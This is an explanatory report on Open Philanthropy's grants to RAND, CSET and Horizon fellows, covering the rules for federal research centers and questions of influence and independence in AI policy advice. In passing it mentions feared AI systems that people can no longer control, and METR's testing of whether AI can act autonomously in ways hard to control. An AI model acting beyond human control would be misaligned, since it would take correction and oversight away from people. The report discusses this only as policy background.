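# Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and AI risk research inside defense research institutions

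## RAND, Open Philanthropy and the question of access and independence

RAND is a nonprofit research institute that has advised the US government, especially the armed forces, since the 1940s. Starting in 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND tens of millions of dollars for work on artificial intelligence (AI) and security. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, a former White House official, could spend much of that money as he saw fit.

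Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone make a pandemic virus or one that people can no longer control. A donor with that worry can fund university departments or advocacy groups, or start its own institute. Funding the work inside a defense research institute should give the donor access to the officials who make decisions. But the research will probably be less independent, since researchers may lean toward what the donor believes or what the Pentagon finds useful.

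### How RAND began, and the four federal centers it runs

RAND dates its start to 1946, when the US Army Air Forces backed Project RAND (short for "research and development") at the Douglas Aircraft Company. According to *RAND Corporation*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website about nonprofits and their funders, the generals and engineers behind the project wanted scientists, industry and the military to keep working together in peacetime as they had during the war. Douglas sold aircraft, which made it an awkward place to produce advice on air power, and on May 14, 1948, RAND became a separate nonprofit. Its $1 million of seed money came from a bank loan and an interest-free loan from a philanthropy, the Ford Foundation. RAND became known for its Cold War work on nuclear deterrence and early contributions to computing, then expanded into health, education and other civilian subjects. Federal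 agencies still supplied about three quarters of its revenue in fiscal 2022.

RAND does much of its government work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a research body that an outside organization runs for a federal agency under a long-term contract, with special access to the agency and special limits on its conduct. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for Congress, Gallo (2026) traces FFRDCs to the laboratories of the Second World War and counts 41 centers, sponsored by 12 agencies. Federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, so an agency can draw on scientists it could not easily hire. Most of the 41 are laboratories, including Los Alamos. Ten are "study and analysis centers", which provide advice.

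RAND runs four centers, all of the advisory kind:

- Project AIR FORCE, which goes back to 1946, works for the Air Force.
- The Arroyo Center, founded in 1982, works for the Army.
- The National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies.
- The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center works for the Department of Homeland Security.

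### What the federal rule gives and takes

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, sets the terms of the relationship between an agency and such a center in section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. An agency that wants a center must first establish that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet the need as effectively. The agency, called the sponsor, then signs an agreement with the organization that will run the center.

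That agreement lasts at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it any number of times, for up to five years each, after a review. *Part 35* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the review to consider whether the center has stayed objective and independent, how quickly it responds, and how well it knows the sponsor's needs. In practice these relationships can last for decades. Gallo notes that one Department of Energy laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

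In return for this long commitment, the sponsor gets an adviser with access "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship" to government data, the confidential data of the government's suppliers, and federal employees and facilities. *Federal Research* (2019), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives an example from 2016, when the Army wanted a study of how long-term budget trends would affect its capabilities. The work required knowledge of defense planning scenarios that would have given a commercial contractor an edge over its competitors, so the Army gave the study to RAND's Arroyo Center. GAO also looked at a pilot program that made it easier for FFRDCs to obtain sensitive data. Of the program's 33 projects, 23 were at RAND's three defense centers. Seven of NDRI's 18 projects dropped out because the researchers found they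 did not need the data, but officials and center staff said the quicker process had made it feasible to use such data.

In exchange, the center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms, so it cannot bid against them for federal contracts, except for the contract to run an FFRDC. It may work for other agencies if the private sector cannot do the job. A rewrite of the rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) keeps these terms but replaces the statement that such competition is "not the Government's intent" with one that centers "must not" engage in it. *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), from MITRE, another nonprofit that runs such centers, describes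 the arrangement as a trade of special access for freedom from conflicts and a promise not to compete.

The independence required by this rule protects the government from an adviser who slants a study for profit, but it does much less to protect the adviser from the government. Pentagon officials told GAO that the sponsor has a degree of control over a center's business affairs, and they considered that control a protection against conflicts of interest.

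The ban on competing applies to the center but not to its parent organization, so RAND as a whole may bid for other work and take foundation money. RAND's *About NSRD*, on the national security division that houses NDRI, places the division's work for philanthropic foundations "outside the FFRDC". A gift to RAND therefore does not give the donor's project access to the Air Force's files, because that access exists to serve the sponsor's own work. The project can still draw on researchers who have worked for the Pentagon, know how it frames its problems, and are trusted by people there. That may well be most of what a donor wants.

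The other feature is a congressional cap on how many staff-years of work the Pentagon may buy from its centers, a staff-year being 1,810 hours of paid technical effort. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* puts the cap at 6,053 staff-years, of which 1,148 go to the study and analysis centers, and requests far exceed it. A Pentagon-funded study of AI catastrophe would therefore have to displace other work that an official had already requested, whereas a privately funded one would not.

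### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has staff who choose its grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays for most of them. To pick a cause, the staff ask how much is at stake, how few other people are working on it, and how much good extra money could do. AI did well on the first two criteria because a catastrophe could affect everyone alive, and hardly any large foundation was funding work on it when Open Philanthropy took up the subject in the mid-2010s. The third was harder to meet because companies build the systems and governments make the rules, and a foundation can do neither. That is a large part of why an institution that governments already listen to looked attractive.

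This way of choosing has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its followers give to malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and AI safety. Many put great weight on catastrophic risks, even improbable ones, because the losses would be so large and might fall on future generations too. People can accept that reasoning and still doubt a particular forecast about AI, or fear AI without having heard of the movement.

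### Three ways of paying for research

How far a funder can shape research depends heavily on the form in which the money arrives. A task order is an agency's instruction to its center to carry out a piece of work. A project grant pays for a study that the institute has proposed or that the two sides have worked out together. A discretionary gift is money for the head of the institution to allocate, with no research product owed to the donor. In outline, and leaving aside special terms in a particular contract, they compare like this:

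| | Who picks the question | Who reviews the report | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government task order | An official asks; the sponsor approves | The institute; the official later rates the work | The government, where the study uses classified or protected data |
| Project grant | Donor and institute, in the proposal | The institute | The institute |
| Discretionary gift | The head of the institute, within any field the gift names | The institute | The institute |

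A task order begins when a Defense Department official needs a question answered. The official's office sets the requirements, proposes a research design and finds the money. The center's main sponsor then checks that the work fits the center's agreed competencies and its allotment of staff-years. GAO found that between 2013 and 2017 the Pentagon's five study and analysis centers, three of them RAND's, began about 600 projects a year for the department, about 93 percent of them at the department's request. RAND says that most of its research is unclassified and free to read online, but it also does classified studies, whose findings go to decisionmakers. Centers must protect the proprietary and sensitive information they receive, so access that improves a study may also keep it out of public view.

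A foundation that makes a project grant cannot classify the research. It can influence the work mainly by rejecting the proposal or declining to fund the next one. A grant agreement could in principle give the funder a say over the text, though RAND's *Research Integrity* promises open publication, disclosure of funders, and policies to ensure intellectual independence.

A discretionary gift requires no proposal. RAND describes philanthropic support as a way to reach questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients, which is an advantage in a fast-moving subject like AI because the president can start a study before any agency asks for it. The donor gives up nearly all formal control, but usually has a fair idea of what the recipient thinks important and may be giving for that reason. The donor's influence then comes from choosing whom to give to, which no contract will show.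 A president who hopes for a second gift also has a reason to spend the first in ways the donor will like, whether or not anyone says so.

### RAND's own checks

RAND reviews its own research, whoever funds it. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), the latest revision of a code from 1997, has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. The standards commit a research team to consult people with different views, weigh those views by the evidence, use suitable methods, and report its assumptions, limitations and sources of support. RAND applies them at the start of a project, during it, and to the finished product. The first review can improve how a team frames its question, but it usually comes after someone has decided to fund work on that question.

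The conflict-of-interest rules apply mainly to individuals. RAND representatives told GAO that they screen employees when they are hired and again for each new project, using an automated tool that compares the project's subject with similar areas of private industry. One employee inherited stock during a project and sold it. Another stepped aside from a project because a spouse worked commercially in the same area. All staff take conflict-of-interest training. DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the purchasing regulation, also covers trustees. Its section *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* bars the department from funding a center if one of its trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy.

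RAND's most detailed published procedure covers only health research, but it illustrates what such rules can cover. Under *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026), researchers report interests including their own and their household's shareholdings above $5,000. Administrators check these against the organizations the research might affect, and RAND's lawyers decide whether a conflict exists. The remedy may be disclosure, a change of staff or the sale of the shares. Salary from RAND does not count as an interest.

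That last exclusion is sensible, since otherwise every employee would have a conflict, but it also shows the limit of this kind of rule. Such screening is good at finding researchers who own shares in a missile company. A foundation poses a different problem when it sells nothing, but has firm views on what the government should do about AI and pays for a whole research program, because no individual researcher need have anything to declare.

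### What access and independence mean

Access is the ability to reach officials, data and decisions that outsiders cannot, and to be heard there. Being heard is harder to measure. One of the clearest examples is a 2010 Project AIR FORCE study of aircraft maintenance, which the Air Force credited with helping it save up to $300 million a year. But GAO reported that in 2019 neither the Pentagon nor the centers' sponsors tracked whether anyone had carried out the centers' recommendations, and some officials doubted that such a count would capture the value of the research.

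Independence covers at least three things, and an institute can have one without the others. Independence of findings is the freedom to publish whatever conclusion the evidence supports, regardless of who funds the work. Independence of agenda is the freedom to choose which questions to study and which policies to consider. Perceived independence is whether officials, legislators and the public believe that the institute is free of its donors and sponsors. An institute can lose perceived independence through suspicion alone, even if its research is sound.

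RAND says that client and grantmaker requests largely drive its topics and questions, while evidence and data alone guide the research. Both statements can be true, but funders can still influence research through the choice of questions. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, reports in *National Academies report examines sponsor influence on health research* that a National Academies workshop on research funding listed the scope of an investigation and its specific questions among the things funders can shape.

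Suppose a donor who fears AI-made pandemics pays an institute for ten studies of AI and biology, then leaves the researchers alone. Some of them conclude that current models would give an attacker little help, and the institute publishes that. Its findings are fully independent. But ten teams have spent a year on biology and none on, say, errors in the software that decides welfare claims, so an official who reads the institute's output could easily think that biology is the main danger from AI.

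## 2019–2022: from a new Georgetown center to the head of RAND

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made its first big investment in advising the US government on AI. It recommended a five-year, $55 million grant for Georgetown University to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that would study how new technologies affect national security, starting with AI. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview with one of CSET's founders, describes this as Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then. The podcast is produced by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy also funds. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who became president of RAND three and a half years later.

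### A grant built around one person

Matheny came from IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He joined in 2009 as a program manager and later became director. While still director, Matheny (2017) explained in a talk to effective altruists how he got there. He had planned to be an architect until he came across a World Bank report on how cheaply different health programs save lives, and he went into global health instead. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from scratch, the first time anyone had done this with a virus. Matheny began to worry that someone would do the same with smallpox or the 1918 influenza, and moved to work on engineered threats. That led him to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied dangers to human survival. He thought others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were better at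 the research than he was, and that he could do more good by getting money to them.

Matheny spent much of the talk arguing that altruists can do a lot of good for their effort in government jobs. IARPA had given one biologist more than $50 million to develop ways of screening the sequences that go into DNA synthesizers, and had set aside a quarter of the money to test whether the work was succeeding. Matheny had seen fairly junior budget staff influence decisions worth billions. He calculated that even a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. Only governments can make some choices, such as whether to go to war or field a weapon. He mentioned think tanks as another way to influence these choices, and advised his listeners to keep moving between government, universities, industry and nonprofits.

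Open Philanthropy based much of its case for the 2019 grant on Matheny, according to its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It talked to leaders in defense, intelligence and policy, in what were effectively reference checks, and concluded that they respected him. Its staff also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and believed he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Open Philanthropy was open about picking someone who already agreed with it about a good deal, and it had little need to tell such a person what to study.

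Open Philanthropy also explained on the page why it would fund policy advice at all. It expected calls for government action to increase if AI kept advancing. Whether a spending program or regulation would then help or hurt would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, so it made sense to have good advisers in place beforehand.

Open Philanthropy also worried about the habits of the officials those advisers would be talking to. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national security circles too often equate a technological lead with security. A lead does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from how a whole system behaves and cannot be found in any one part. Examples of such effects include arms races and crises in which each side is tempted to strike first for fear of losing its weapons. Open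 Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of these kinds, and that chasing superiority could make them much worse. Before it funded CSET, it had already tried to spread this view by paying for outreach about Danzig's report.

Open Philanthropy listed several reservations. So little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might not yet be possible. New organizations often run into unforeseen problems. The plan also depended so heavily on Matheny that Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

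Open Philanthropy's remaining worry was that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring on heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, which could be premature. It trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Open Philanthropy wrote about this concern in 2019, but by 2023 critics were accusing its grantees of pushing Congress toward licenses for AI developers.

### What CSET became

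Most of the founding team had worked in national security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology in the CIA's open-source branch, and Dewey Murdick had been a senior scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states, was a faculty fellow. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

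CSET's early work extended beyond AI catastrophe, its funder's worst fear. In 2019, for example, Toner testified before a commission that Congress had set up to consider the risks of engagement with China, and her advice did not depend on any concern about catastrophe. She prepared partly from CSET's draft reports. As she told Wiblin and Harris, her main message was that the commissioners should stop thinking of AI as something the United States could lock inside its borders, like a rocket or an aircraft. Researchers were publishing nearly all their advances online, and companies were giving away the software for building models. She also suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any policy proposal to see whether it still made sense.

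Toner thought such work might matter in a crisis because a person with slightly different concerns, in the right meeting, can change what happens. She cited Robert Caro's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Robert Kennedy influenced the decisions because he was thinking more about civilians than the others in the room were. Matheny had made a similar point to the effective altruists in 2017.

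Open Philanthropy's grant pages list two more grants to CSET in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million over three years for general support in August. With the original $55 million, the total is $101.92 million. Press reports often give the total as $97 million, which is the first grant plus a $42 million increase that CSET announced. The $42 million does not match either 2021 grant or their sum. The grant pages are probably more reliable, because they itemize the awards and their total fits CSET's statement that its funding for 2019 to 2025 came to more than $100 million.

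Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, between the two later grants, so Open Philanthropy had to face the question it had raised in 2019. It made the larger grant after he left, when Murdick was director. By then the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, and former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. CSET also pointed to citations by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, but these are weaker evidence of influence because Matheny was one of the commissioners.

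Murdick thought the new grant gave CSET more freedom to find the most important problems. *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, quotes him calling the first grant "basically a risk" and describing the new one as a validation. General support does allow more freedom than a series of small contracts, each with its own deadline. CSET's other donors were few and gave much less. The largest named one, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, eventually committed $5 million over five years to a project on AI and cybersecurity, according to CSET. The researchers could therefore pick their subjects in any given year, but the center's survival over several years depended largely on one funder's continued approval.

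### Borrowed staff in the White House

Matheny held three linked technology posts in the Biden White House until June 2022, split between its science office and the National Security Council. While there, he used a law little known outside Washington to recruit Buchanan, who by then directed CyberAI, CSET's cybersecurity project.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from other institutions. Congress mainly wanted to strengthen state and local governments, and at first agencies sent federal experts to help them. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) recounts that within about five years agencies had begun using the law to bring in outsiders. Borrowed staff remain employees of their home institution and can keep their salary there, which may be well above government pay. While they serve, they count as federal employees for most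 purposes, including the ethics laws. In 2022 they filled almost one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation.

Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the head of an agency can approve an assignment of up to two years. Universities and FFRDCs like RAND's may lend staff. Sometimes the agency repays the lender for the salary in full, and sometimes the lender pays it, perhaps with a donor's money. The potential for a conflict of interest depends heavily on who paid.

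The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes Buchanan's arrangement from files that the conservative news outlet obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

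The article then argues that there were conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic in a $124 million round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

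The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's White House work, so taxpayers paid for it, and the files do not establish that Open Philanthropy did. CSET credits another foundation, Hewlett, with funding the January 2020 launch of CyberAI, his project there. Anthropic's letter came years after Matheny hired Buchanan, and many people wanted to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons unrelated to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner itself grants that ties to CSET do not mean that the center or its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

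The files are good evidence of a more ordinary kind of influence. When Matheny needed an AI adviser in 2021, he turned to the center he had run. Open Philanthropy's choice of whom to fund in 2019 had therefore helped determine who was available and known to him, even though nobody gave an instruction or broke a rule.

Buchanan told the paper that he had strictly followed the law and ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said he had taken leave from his professorship to serve, that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts.

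Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already begun investigating the practice in 2024. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced letters to four agencies. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, Cruz (2024) noted that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House reported in April 2024 that they had finished those due within 180 days, having hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work and suggested it might have been borrowed staff paid by outsiders. He cited associates of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who worked in the White House science office, and fellows whose salaries he said Moskovitz was paying at the National Security Council and two departments.

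The arithmetic does little to support Cruz's argument, because agencies could also have given the tasks to existing employees, as he acknowledges in his letter. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Citing a 2022 GAO review, he pointed out that agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, which makes it hard to count them or see who pays.

Cui and colleagues agree that the public should know more about senior assignments, but they warn against treating every use of the Act alike. A borrowed statistician who evaluates a program raises few concerns, while someone who hands out grants or exercises the powers of an office that normally needs Senate confirmation raises many. They also think that for some technical jobs, the government's only alternative is to leave the work undone.

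### Horizon and the placing of fellows

Open Philanthropy also funded a more direct route into government. In 2022 it gave nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET, and that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023.

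The program became widely known through *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation (Bordelon, 2023). Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET. Horizon placed fellows with both parties, with nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by the Washington Examiner's later count.

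Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby using a seemingly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy staff.

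Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. In a document it updated in August 2022, however, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also praised ideological diversity and said candidates needed no particular worldview. People who know the program say its fellows disagree with one another, and some fellows have published attacks on predictions of an AI apocalypse.

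The two sides also disagreed about who would profit if Congress acted on the funder's concerns. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply with it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both had ties to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Levine said that rules for the most powerful models would impose extra costs on those companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. That answers the suspicion of private gain fairly well, but not the objection that a donor with strong convictions was paying for staff who help write laws. That objection would apply even if he had owned no shares.

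### RAND chooses a president

Matheny went from the White House to RAND rather than back to CSET. On June 7, 2022, RAND named him its sixth president and chief executive, to succeed Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011 (RAND, 2022). He started on July 5. A search committee had considered nearly 200 people. Michael Leiter, chair of RAND's board of trustees, said the committee had also consulted staff, clients, grantmakers and donors about the kind of leader RAND needed. Leiter praised Matheny's vision, research experience and decades of reading RAND's work, including in senior government jobs.

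Neither Leiter nor Matheny mentioned AI catastrophe or Open Philanthropy in the announcement, and Leiter did not name the donors he had consulted. Matheny, who had led an intelligence research agency and recently worked at the White House, was an obvious candidate for RAND in any case. But his appointment changed what Open Philanthropy could do, because someone it had already trusted with $55 million now ran one of the Pentagon's oldest advisers. Its gifts to RAND began the following year.

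### How the routes compare

Defense research bodies other than RAND might have taken up the subject. MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also run federally funded centers, and all three work on AI. MITRE helped compile a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. The Software Engineering Institute has studied how defense and intelligence agencies can build reliable and secure AI systems, and IDA has studied how the Pentagon should test autonomous systems. Federal sponsors pay for most of what these bodies do. Some of this work would help against the dangers Open Philanthropy feared, but an official who wants to avoid buying software that fails can order it without believing in those dangers.

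IDA is the most like RAND of them, since its main center also produces studies and analysis for the Pentagon, while MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute do more engineering. But RAND had long done civilian research with foundation money alongside its government work, so it was already equipped to accept a large private gift. That history and Matheny's presence probably explain the choice of RAND better than any difference in the quality of the research.

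| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Main drawback for a donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New university center, such as CSET | Mostly one foundation | The center | It has to earn a reputation from nothing |
| Academic lent to government, such as Buchanan | In his case, the government | The government office | The donor has no say over the work |
| Placed fellow, as at Horizon | Donors, through a nonprofit | The host office | The fellow may look like the donor's agent |
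| Private gift to an established institute, such as RAND | The foundation | The institute | The institute has other clients to please |
| Sponsored study at a federal center | A federal agency | The center, on the agency's question | An official has to want the study |

### The case for an established institute, and the objections

Open Philanthropy's 2019 reasoning was about funding a new center at Georgetown. This report partly reconstructs the case for funding RAND, a much older institution, from that reasoning, Matheny's statements and how RAND works. The case depends on four premises, all of which are open to doubt.

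First, officials have to trust institutions they already know. Open Philanthropy clearly cared about this, because it asked defense and intelligence leaders what they thought of Matheny before it funded him. RAND had been advising the Air Force for more than 70 years, so officials would already know it. But CSET's record fits this premise poorly, because the center had staff in the White House and citations in government reports within about three years of opening. Perhaps the reputations that matter most belong to people like Matheny and Hannas, who can take them to a new institution. Trust also depends on who is in power, so an institute may lose it when the government changes. Matheny remarked in 2017 that the Heritage Foundation had substantial influence on the first Trump administration, whereas earlier administrations had listened to Brookings and the Center for a New American Security.

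The second premise is that researchers with security clearances see more. Someone who has read classified assessments of foreign weapons programs can tell which public fears are exaggerated and which are too mild, and is less likely to waste an official's time. But they are also less free to talk. Matheny began his 2017 talk by explaining that he had no slides because slides are harder to get through government review. A privately funded project also does not get the federal centers' files. For AI, companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and a government clearance does not give access to it.

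Expertise must also last longer than one grant, and an established institute looks strongest here. RAND has other clients and a staff that would remain if its president left, although a team hired with gift money may not survive the end of the gifts. Open Philanthropy said it made CSET's grant so large partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started, and it worried about what would happen if the center's founder, Matheny, left. CSET survived his departure better than Open Philanthropy had feared. Years later, 80,000 Hours introduced Toner on a podcast as CSET's interim director and called the center possibly the most influential think tank in its field, though 80,000 Hours is also funded by Open Philanthropy.

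The last premise is that an institute's standards keep its work rigorous. RAND has reviewers, a code of research practice and a reputation to lose, and a new advocacy group may have none of these. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis or outcomes. But those guidelines apply to RAND's research products, and people at RAND can influence policy in other ways. In April 2023 one of its researchers, Jeff Alstott, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to a group of outside policy organizations and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He told the email's recipients that it was "not a RAND report". Hiday said that Alstott had asked the recipients to keep it private because it was unfinished. A congressional aide who received the proposal could still easily have trusted it as RAND's work,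 even though it had not gone through the review that RAND reports normally do.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that an established institute makes advice more influential. An adviser's mistakes also do more harm when the adviser has more access. Matheny's 2017 calculation multiplies the chance of affecting a decision by the size of the decision, but leaves out the chance of making the decision worse. Open Philanthropy did consider that possibility when it funded CSET, and worried about causing premature regulation.

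Even if the adviser is right about AI catastrophe, the advice may also crowd out something more urgent. Raji thought that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Hiday answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks at the same time as other risks. That is true of analysts, and RAND has enough of them to study both. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, was thinking about Congress, which in his experience pays attention to a technology once and then moves on.

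## 2023–2025: the gifts and what RAND built with them

In April 2023, nine months after Jason Matheny became president of RAND, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He used it to start a training program in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* briefly explains that Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed Open Philanthropy, and that its team thought RAND could use the money well.

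By September 2025 Open Philanthropy had made six more gifts to RAND for AI work, which brought the total to $42 million.

| Award date | Amount | Use | Recommended by | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser | Matheny's discretion |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; RAND's graduate school; new China center | Luke Muehlhauser | Matheny's discretion |
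| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser | Matheny's discretion |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | — | Matheny's discretion |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) | Trevor Levin | Matheny's discretion |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser | Matheny's discretion |
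| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a program that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities | — | For the named program |

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, and Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team. For most of the RAND gifts, Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences and no reservations, though it had published its reservations at some length when it funded CSET in 2019.

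Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, again for Matheny to allocate. It describes the purpose as research on preventing and preparing for pandemics, along with training more people to work on them. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants, recommended the gift. Open Philanthropy had announced it by May 2024, but it probably dates from before October 2023. RAND recorded $32.7 million in contributions between October 2023 and September 2024, and the AI gifts from those months total $24 million. Adding $14 million would exceed the recorded amount, unless RAND recorded some of the money under a different heading. The biosecurity gift brings the total to $56 million.

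### An earlier grant, for a report on marijuana

RAND had taken money from the same funders once before, on very different terms. In 2014 Vermont was considering legalizing marijuana, and a new state law required officials to report on the likely consequences. The state found only $20,000 for the report. Beau Kilmer, co-director of RAND's Drug Policy Research Center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and he had asked other foundations for money without success. Good Ventures paid the missing $103,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*.

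When they paid for the report, the funders knew its question, lead researcher and deadline, and they expected most of it to review what had happened in Colorado, Washington and Uruguay. RAND's rates seemed fairly high to them, and they worried that Vermont might never act on the report.

The April 2023 gift was more than 50 times as large, and Open Philanthropy named no study, researcher or deadline. It relied instead on its opinion of Matheny.

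### What Matheny decided

The August 2024 gift of $6 million to RAND is the simplest example of how these gifts worked. Levin recommended it to Open Philanthropy, and Matheny allocated it to TASP, RAND's center for technology and security policy. Open Philanthropy mentions no particular project, so the center and its managers were left to choose the studies.

Open Philanthropy does not say whether Matheny told its staff how he planned to use each gift before they approved it. He very likely did, at least in outline, since few funders would give someone $10 million without asking, but he was free to change his plans later.

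Matheny spent some of the money on things that a donor worried about AI catastrophe might not have picked. The October 2023 gift came from Open Philanthropy's program on potential risks from advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny put part of it into the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which trains policy analysts, and part into a new center for the study of China. That is some evidence that his discretion was real, though Open Philanthropy does not say how much went to each use. The later descriptions are even less informative. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the October 2023 list of uses word for word and still calls the China center "new" 19 months later.

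The timing of the gifts probably gave Open Philanthropy more influence than their terms did. CSET began with one large grant meant to last five years, while RAND received seven AI gifts in 29 months, five of them for $6 million or less. Open Philanthropy could have stopped giving after any of them if it disliked what RAND was doing, though there is no sign that it ever threatened to.

### The Canary gift

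Open Philanthropy's September 2025 gift of $10 million was for Canary, a collaboration between RAND and METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR studies whether AI systems can act on their own in ways that would be hard to control, while RAND mostly studies whether people could misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon.

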